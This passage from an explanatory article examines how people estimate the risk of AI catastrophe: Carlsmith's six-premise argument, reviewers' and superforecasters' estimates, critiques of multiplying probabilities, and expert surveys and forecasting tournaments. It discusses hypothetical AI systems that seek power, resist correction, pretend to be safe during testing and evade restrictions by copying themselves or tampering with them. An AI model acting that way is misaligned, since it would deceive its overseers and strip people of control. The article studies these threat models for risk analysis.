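| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
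| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high. It describes how good and how consistent the evidence for a finding is. An assessor might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin tested thousands of times and to a coin nobody has tossed, but would have high confidence in the first figure and low confidence in the second.

Even the IPCC's defined terms for probability leave room for assumptions. Its 2007 report called a climate sensitivity between 2°C and 4.5°C "likely". Weitzman took this to mean a probability between 66% and 90%, presumably because the IPCC would have said "very likely" if it were higher. That leaves 10% to 34% outside the range, and he assigned half of this to values above 4.5°C, which gave him 5% to 17%. If most of the remainder belongs above 4.5°C, the chance of such high sensitivity could be almost twice as large. The report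 said only that values substantially above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded", which is compatible with both the heavy tail and the thin one.

In its 2021 report the IPCC gave more attention to what it calls low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. These include the collapse of ice sheets, abrupt changes in ocean circulation and warming well above the range it considers very likely. The probability of such an outcome may be low or unknown, so the IPCC often describes how it could happen and what its effects would be, but doesn't estimate its probability. An economist who wants to calculate an expected loss still has to supply that estimate.

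Readers often misjudge the terms that the IPCC defines numerically. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. The answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". They were closer to the official meanings when the numerical range appeared beside the term in the sentence.

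## AI catastrophe as a chain of premises

Economists who study extreme warming can extend a curve from smaller losses, but people who estimate the risk from advanced AI have no record of similar disasters to extend. Some of them instead list the steps that would have to happen for a catastrophe, give each a probability and multiply. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did this for the danger that people lose control of AI systems that seek power. He estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070.

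### Six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain by holding power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He worries about them because power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A system with the wrong goal might therefore resist attempts to correct it.

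The table gives the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column gives the probability that that premise and all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
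| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had doubts about premise 2 mainly because collections of specialised systems might be able to do most jobs without this kind of planning. On premise 3, he thought ordinary testing would expose many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them, unless the systems successfully pretended to be safe. He expected smaller failures to give warning before one that caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. He admitted he hadn't thought much about premise 6.

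He also asked readers not to rely on the total. His estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Using low values for every premise gave about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities he had changed.

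Events have come closest to confirming premise 2. Companies now build and sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so it is hard to argue that planning has little commercial use. Premise 1 also looks more likely than it did in 2021, although it requires strategic awareness as well as skill. No AI system has done damage on the scale of premise 4, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, still describes many proposed scenarios as dependent on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated.

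Raising the first two premises to 95% each and leaving the rest unchanged increases the product from 5.1% to 8.9%. Raising both to 100% would increase it only to 9.9%. Any estimate above 10% that uses the same premises therefore needs a higher probability for at least one of the later ones, for which there is less evidence.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy collected reviews from twelve people, including philosophers and AI researchers, and asked them for their own probabilities. It later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the same questions to superforecasters. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives the superforecasters' median answers from May 2023. In the table, the product is a reviewer's six answers multiplied together, and the stated total is the reviewer's own overall figure.

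| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
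| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | not separate | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | | | 77% | over 77% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2% |
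| Anonymous 2 | over 99% (unclear) | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | | below 0.001% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |

Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrived at an overall probability of 2%, but for quite different reasons. Wallace thought people would probably not build such systems by 2070. The anonymous reviewer thought they probably would, but that warnings and corrections would prevent a trillion-dollar failure. A survey that collected only overall probabilities would have missed this disagreement.

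The largest disagreements are about whether safe systems are much harder to build (premise 3) and whether people could regain control (premise 5). Thorstad's overall estimate is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his answers on these two premises alone account for a factor of 32,000. Kokotajlo also differs most from Carlsmith on these premises, but gives higher probabilities. Thorstad had asked for a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with many different goals will do so, and Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such proofs.

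The superforecasters gave a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their overall estimate was lower than his because of the last three premises, especially the 5% they gave to permanent disempowerment. They also gave only 40% to premise 6, which is largely a question of value. Carlsmith cited this as another reason not to defer to them, and he lowered his own estimate only somewhat.

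People may have interpreted the premises differently. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then. The two definitions differ, so the answers are compatible, but Carlsmith doubted whether the difference justified so large a gap.

### Probabilities that depend on one another

A chain of premises seems unusually open because readers can dispute every number, but the assumptions involved in multiplying those numbers are easier to miss. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, identified three ways the multiplication can go wrong, using an example from politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump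 then passed the first four. On Silver's numbers he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured each later stage using his original opinion of Trump. A candidate who has already won four stages is evidently stronger than that opinion allowed. Suppose, similarly, that controlling the goals of advanced AI will turn out to be either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every premise has a 50% chance, and

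0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

But anyone who learned that the first premise was true would think the hard case more likely. The second premise should then have a probability of 82%, and the third, given the other two, 89%:

0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36.5%.

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in this way, so his formula is correct. The hidden assumption is that he adjusted each probability enough when he imagined the earlier premises being true, which he warned is difficult for people to do. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example from cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had estimated the odds of success in many steps, and his numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. The reader suggested that if they did go well, cryonics had probably become a large and successful industry, and most of the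 later obstacles would then be smaller.

### Routes outside the chain

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives the probability of one route to catastrophe, so using the product as the total risk leaves out every other route. Somebody might, for example, release a dangerous system by accident although it did not look attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. As in Ord and colleagues' formula for safety reports, a full estimate must include the probability of catastrophe when the argument fails. If that probability is 3% when at least one premise is false, Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes 5.1% + (0.03 × 94.9%), or about 8%. Carlsmith acknowledged that his product was a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

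Carlsmith's question also excludes AI that helps people seize power, and forms of misalignment that don't involve seeking power. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide the causes of risk into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, such as a gradual dependence on AI that leaves people unable to manage without it. Carlsmith's chain covers only part of the misalignment category, so his 5% is not an estimate of all existential risk from AI. Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

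The gap is larger for Kokotajlo, whose answers to the separate premises multiply to 44% but who put the overall probability at 65%. He had raised concerns about multiplying stages, so he may have thought the chain missed other routes to catastrophe, or that his answers were too cautious.

### Counting the steps

People tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If they do this at every step, adding steps lowers the product. Suppose a forecaster splits premise 5 into three parts: the AI systems escape correction, they gain control of essential resources, and people never regain it. The three parts must average about 74% to multiply to Carlsmith's 40%. A forecaster who cautiously gives each part 60% gets 22%, which lowers the total from 5.1% to 2.8%. The forecaster is now more confident that there will be no catastrophe, without any new evidence.

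The superforecasters' answers may show this effect. Their median probabilities for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked about all the premises together. Part of the gap could come from multiplying medians, since the median for each premise can come from a different person. Carlsmith tried to guard against the effect by restating his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives about 5% again. This check is weak because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the two versions.

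### Objections and replies

Yudkowsky advises people never to reason in this way. Several readers of his post thought he had gone too far by calling a method a fallacy when the problem was particular mistakes. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project broke questions into stages all the time. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and a reader who had followed the exchange thought Kaufman had not made the errors Yudkowsky described. Kaufman had already replaced the cryonics estimate with a version that left out the steps most likely to succeed.

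Carlsmith accepts that the biases exist, but he doesn't think forecasting the conclusion directly is the remedy. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that if a claim isn't split into premises, it can be hard to see how many separate things it requires. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the opposite mistake, a tendency to forget to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events, which makes the final outcome seem too likely.

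*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that an author can also push a probability up by listing alternatives. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, give a 40% chance of at least one. If survival depends on six independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, the risk of catastrophe is 74%. A sceptic will be tempted to list the conditions for disaster, while a worried person will be tempted to list the conditions for survival.

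Soares prefers the second list. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he thought even this was somewhat low. His answer is about 17 times higher than Carlsmith's, and the number of steps can't explain the gap because both multiplied the same three premises. They differ most on the last premise, that misaligned systems will permanently disempower humanity once people deploy them. Carlsmith gave it 20% and Soares 95%.

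Soares thinks that an AI's power could rise abruptly at some level of ability. A system that has worked out 90% of the design for a microscopic machine can't do 90% of what the finished machine would do, so people might get little warning before an AI can defeat them. Carlsmith answered that most technologies improve gradually once they start to work. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years before one could cross the Atlantic. He was more convinced by another of Soares's comparisons, that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds cannot. Their dispute is mainly about how AI will develop, so combining the probabilities differently would not settle it.

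### Ranges in place of single numbers

Carlsmith used one number for each premise, although he was unsure of all of them. Froolow, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaced each number with a distribution and concluded that the risk was lower than Carlsmith's figure suggested. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes this analysis and reproduces the effect. As the uncertainty about each premise grows, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%. The article also explains why this fall does not mean that knowing less about a danger makes it smaller.

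Suppose that each of six premises has a probability of either 30% or 90%, and that an analyst thinks the two values equally likely and the premises unrelated. The average for each premise is 60%. Multiplying the averages gives

0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7%.

The analyst could instead work out the product for each of the 64 combinations of high and low values. In the middle case, three premises are high and three are low:

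0.9³ × 0.3³ ≈ 2.0%.

The median is therefore 2.0%, but the mean is still 4.7%. Low values shrink a product quickly, so most combinations give a small answer, but a few give a very large one. At least five premises are high in 11% of the combinations, and these combinations contribute more than half of the mean.

If the 64 combinations represent the analyst's own uncertainty, her probability of catastrophe is the mean risk across them. Any of them may be correct, so the dangerous ones count in proportion to their chance of being right. The median is the risk in a typical combination. The article concludes that the apparent fall in risk is an illusion for anyone asking how likely a catastrophe is.

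Froolow's title, *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, alludes to a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. They also multiplied several uncertain quantities, but the effect they found is real because they asked a different question, namely how likely it is that the number of other civilisations in the galaxy is below one. That chance depends on how many combinations of values give a tiny product, and uncertainty makes such combinations more common even when the average number of civilisations is large.

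The mean holds steady only if the premises are unrelated. For two uncertain quantities x and y, the rule is

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov, is positive when high values of x tend to go with high values of y. If the six premises in the example were always all high or all low, the mean would be 27% instead of 4.7%. The article concedes that real covariances are probably not zero, but its model leaves them out.

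The omission appears to matter, judging by the nine reviewers who answered all six questions. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's answers and then averaging the nine products gives 11%. The second figure is higher largely because reviewers such as Kokotajlo and Lifland were more worried than Carlsmith at almost every step.

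### An interactive model

The article accompanies a model that anyone can run in a web browser. Users set a slider for each of Carlsmith's premises and see how the probability of catastrophe changes. They can also load the reviewers' answers, or spread each probability over a range as wide as the reviewers' disagreement. With that range, half of the hypothetical experts put the risk below 1%, and a tenth put it above 15%.

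The article reports a "median among the reviewers" of 9.15%, but the median of the twelve stated totals in the table above lies between 2% and 3.5%. The 9.15% figure is close to the product of the median answers to each premise, so it probably doesn't represent the middle reviewer. The mean of the twelve totals is about 17%.

The model also lets users give some weight to five arguments that don't rely on the premises. One compares AI to a new species that displaces an older one, and another is based on how rare it would be for this century to be the most important in history. The other three use the track records of existential warnings, of long-range forecasts in general, and of predictions that a technology will transform society. Suppose a user gets 5% from the premises and 1% from the other arguments. A simple weighted average is 4% if the premises count three times as much, and 3% if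 the two count equally. The choice of weights is another assumption, though it is visible in this model.

Participants in a workshop on the model had trouble with the premises. Premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of damage before humanity loses control, but people might hand power to an AI system that had behaved well and acquired its resources legally. Premise 3 can also be true while some developers have safe systems, which they could use to defend against dangerous ones. Anyone who estimates premise 4 therefore has to average over some worlds with strong defences and others with none, and a single slider doesn't show how they averaged them.

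### Pathways without probabilities

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* traces how an initial failure could spread, overcome attempts to stop it and become a catastrophe, without multiplying probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki then ask separately whether people could preserve or restore what they need for a viable future. Carlsmith's premise 5 combines the questions of catastrophe and recovery, since "permanently" covers both losing control and never getting it back. His 40% would result, for example, if 80% of takeovers succeeded at first and half of those proved permanent. A reader who accepted that 80% but thought recovery almost impossible would raise the 40% to nearly 80%, and the total from 5.1% to about 10%.

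The paper also describes a second pathway, without a sudden disaster. People gradually pass important decisions to AI, institutions come to depend on it, and eventually nobody has a realistic way to take the decisions back. This pathway doesn't depend on premise 4. Sienicki and Sienicki don't assign a probability to either pathway. This avoids false precision, but it also means readers can't calculate which step matters most.

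Others would like to replace personal judgement with a formal model. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider a more extreme claim than Carlsmith's, that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. They don't say whether they believe the claim. They examine an argument for it and identify what a model must include to test that argument. For example, someone who predicts that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves can't test the prediction in a model where the Moon stands still.

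They arrive at five conditions:

| What the model needs | Example that falls short |
|---|---|
| Its designers meant it to be a reasonably accurate picture of the subject | Chess as a model of medieval war |
| Ideas such as "human" and "harm" are built from simpler parts | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference centre full of fixed objects |
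| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash |
| The AI has some way around restrictions, such as using other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or doing something its designers did not foresee | *The Sims*, whose characters react too rigidly to serve as other agents |

A rigorous proof would also require that experts can work out the AI's best strategy, and each of the five conditions makes that harder. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger, if it exists. The five conditions apply to models that test this one argument, though the researchers expect them to carry over to similar arguments. The conditions don't rule out Carlsmith's chain, which doesn't simulate anything, but they help explain why nobody has been able to replace his 40% for premise 3 with a calculation.

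### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The reviewers' totals range from 0.00002% to over 77%, a difference of more than six orders of magnitude. Meteorologists seldom disagree widely about the chance of rain on a given day, and when they do, the weather soon shows who was closer, but no such test exists for human extinction. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* concludes that a decision based on any average of the reviewers' numbers would be hard to defend, even though its authors favour putting numbers on the risk. Carlsmith adds a selection problem, which is that the people he talks to most about AI are unusually worried about it and he can't fully correct for their influence.

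Carlsmith argues that people who care about the future bet on it whether or not they write down the odds. This is his reply to a sceptic who might conclude that a government should ignore these probabilities and act only on harms it can measure. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as though the risk is small or the remedies are poor. Carlsmith also thinks a rough number communicates more than a phrase such as "significant risk".

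*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* cites a precedent from California, where 22 organisations had argued for decades over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After analysts introduced a shared model, 20 of the organisations agreed on a plan, and the state made it law. The case suggests that a shared model can help people negotiate, but it is weaker evidence that a model of AI risk would be accurate. Engineers had removed oil platforms before, so the people in that dispute could check much of what went into the model.

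Some decisions don't require an accurate risk estimate. A cheap precaution that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1% would be justified by the overall estimates of ten of the twelve reviewers, while one that is worthwhile only above 10% would be justified by the estimates of four. The reviewers' disagreement therefore matters far more for expensive measures than for cheap ones, although Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so these counts don't measure expert opinion in general.

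People also often warn that something will happen unless others act, but state the warning as if they were predicting that others will not act. Carlsmith tried to avoid this. Part of the 35% chance he gives to premise 4 being false comes from his expectation that companies and governments would respond to earlier failures. A government that cites his 5% as a reason to regulate is therefore citing an estimate that already allows for some regulation.

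A government also can't work out from the total how much good a policy would do. A testing rule that prevented a fifth of the trillion-dollar failures would lower premise 4 from 65% to 52% and, if nothing else changed, the total risk from 5.1% to 4.1%. But the rule might catch only failures that people would have contained anyway. The remaining failures would then be more dangerous on average, which would raise premise 5 from 40% to 50% and leave the total at 5.1%.

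## AI catastrophe in surveys and forecasting tournaments

Most people who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe give only a total, often called their p(doom), which hides disagreements about the underlying assumptions. For example, David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both put Carlsmith's scenario at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace's figure was low because he doubted that people would build the AI systems it describes by 2070, so rapid progress in AI should alarm him much more than the other reviewer.

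The totals may also refer to different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) asked forecasters about extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that kept eight billion people well fed would be a catastrophe only under the first definition.

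A total also depends on what the respondent expects governments to do. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 40% if governments leave AI companies alone and 5% if they step in, and gives a 30% chance that they leave the companies alone. Her overall estimate is

(0.3 × 40%) + (0.7 × 5%) = 15.5%.

If a pollster tells her to assume that nobody intervenes, she should answer 40%, although none of her beliefs have changed.

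Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what experts know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Its author thinks this gap in knowledge influences how experts judge the risk. The reverse is also possible, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

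### Four ways to ask researchers

Grace and her colleagues ran their survey in autumn 2023 and received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Nearly all of them answered a general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI. Each also received one of three questions about extinction at random. In the table, "extinction" includes similarly severe disempowerment, as in the wording above.

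| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

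The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet people asked the narrower question gave higher answers. With samples this large, a difference of 3.2 percentage points between the means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey found a similar difference. The most likely reason is that a danger is easier to imagine when the question includes a specific cause.

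The mean in the last row is just as odd, because it is little more than half the mean in the first row. The question in the last row covers any extremely bad outcome and assumes that extremely capable AI exists, so the answers should if anything be higher. Respondents to this question had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and leaving room for the good outcomes may have lowered the highest answers. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to this question fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean in the first row rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The apparent trend in researchers' concern therefore depends on the question.

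The choice between the median and the mean matters more than any of these wordings. On the first question, the mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%. The median describes the typical researcher, but the mean is better for a reader who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, for the same reason that it is the right summary of one analyst's uncertainty about Carlsmith's premises. However, the mean also gives full weight to high answers that were given carelessly.

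Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, a normal rate for so large a survey. Roughly 40% of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. The true share among everyone contacted could range from 6%, if no non-respondents would have given that answer, to 91%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are very unlikely, but quoting 40% as the view of AI researchers assumes that respondents resemble non-respondents.

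Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill in forecasting. They found even larger wording effects in questions about when AI would outperform people, and treat such effects as evidence that the combined answers are not an accurate guide.

### A lecture audience at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put almost the same question to the audience at a talk by Soares. About 180 people attended the talk, which took place in March 2026 and was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares's own estimate for Carlsmith's scenario was over 77%. After the talk, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median answer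 beforehand was in the range of 40% to 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023.

The most obvious reason for the gap is that the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Kestin and Soares also told them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes the possibility that regulation would lower the risk. AI had advanced in the more than two years between the surveys. The researchers could type in any number, but the audience had to choose among seven ranges. Only two of these were below 20%, which may have suggested that low answers were unusual, and the lowest range included estimates as different as one in a million and 4%. Since the surveys differed in all these ways, nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap.

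Comparing the same people's answers before and after is more useful, because the wording and the ranges stayed the same. The median rose by 20 points, to the range of 60% to 80%, but this overstates the change because the median could move only from one range to another. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject gave a higher answer afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower answer and the rest didn't change theirs.

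It is hard to tell from this whether the newcomers had learned something or had simply heard one persuasive speaker. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, though their answers were anonymous. No comparison group heard the opposite case.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys record what people think before anyone has challenged them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see what happened when people had months to argue. It lasted from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. Clancy's report takes its pandemic forecasts from this tournament.

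Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and could revise them. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists for a second round of argument and revision. Finally, each merged team saw the other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise once more. Clancy reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on this.

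Paying people for accurate forecasts of human extinction is difficult because nobody would be alive to receive the money if it happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned before the tournament, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that ordinary forecasting contests suit the subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions whose answers would be known by 2024 or 2030. On some questions they also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. Prizes for predicting others' forecasts can be paid at once, but they reward knowledge of other people's opinions, which is a good substitute for accuracy only if those opinions are well founded.

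By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and the median specialist gave 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%, an eightfold difference. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers had expected argument to bring the groups closer together.

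In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that even a clever person might not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

### Percentages and odds

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. These answers fall between those of the superforecasters and the specialists, so all three groups might seem to have had roughly the same size of risk in mind.

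A follow-up survey of people from the same sample undermines that impression. This time respondents completed the phrase "1 in X" and saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

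People seldom see percentages below 1% in daily life, so someone who only means that extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 2%. Odds prompt people to give much smaller numbers, and the examples probably did too. The typical respondent rated extinction as slightly less likely than a newborn becoming president. Because the organisers changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, the test can't separate their effects. To separate them, the organisers would also have to show some people odds with only common events as examples, and others percentages with rare ones.

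Most respondents probably had no numerical opinion before being asked and judged what counted as a small number by the form of the question, so neither answer is their true opinion.

Grace and colleagues think that quantitative training may protect AI researchers from the effect. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher answers, which makes a drop to one in millions unlikely. Superforecasters, who constantly work with probabilities, should be even less susceptible. But the organisers tested only the public. If specialists shifted by a factor of ten, far less than 600,000, their 3% would fall to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

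### How the early AI forecasts fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had done so more badly. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
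|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the results favour the specialists by a factor closer to two to four than to the product of the four ratios, which is about 65. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the questions were independent tests, but language models improved quickly at almost everything in those years, and anyone who failed to expect that would have missed all four.

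The specialists' advantage also disappears outside AI. Both groups expected too much from green technology, and the specialists were further off. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer only on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a rule that predicted no change.

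The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. Even a strong result on the questions about AI benchmarks would mainly be evidence about how fast AI improves, and the two sides disagree at least as much about what very capable AI would do.

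### Searching for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject, AI. It recruited 11 participants who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which is fairly good evidence against Alexander's explanation.

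The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. They had changed their minds about the response to the danger, and a probability reported alone doesn't show what response the forecaster expects.

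The organisers also asked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. They measured how informative a question was by asking each participant for the probability of a yes and for the risk of catastrophe given a yes and given a no. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the size of the effects they found with a concerned participant at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, each of whom gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true:

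Concerned: (0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) ≈ 25%

Sceptic: (0.2 × 3.37%) + (0.8 × 0.41%) ≈ 1%.

For at least half of each group, at least one question was about 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

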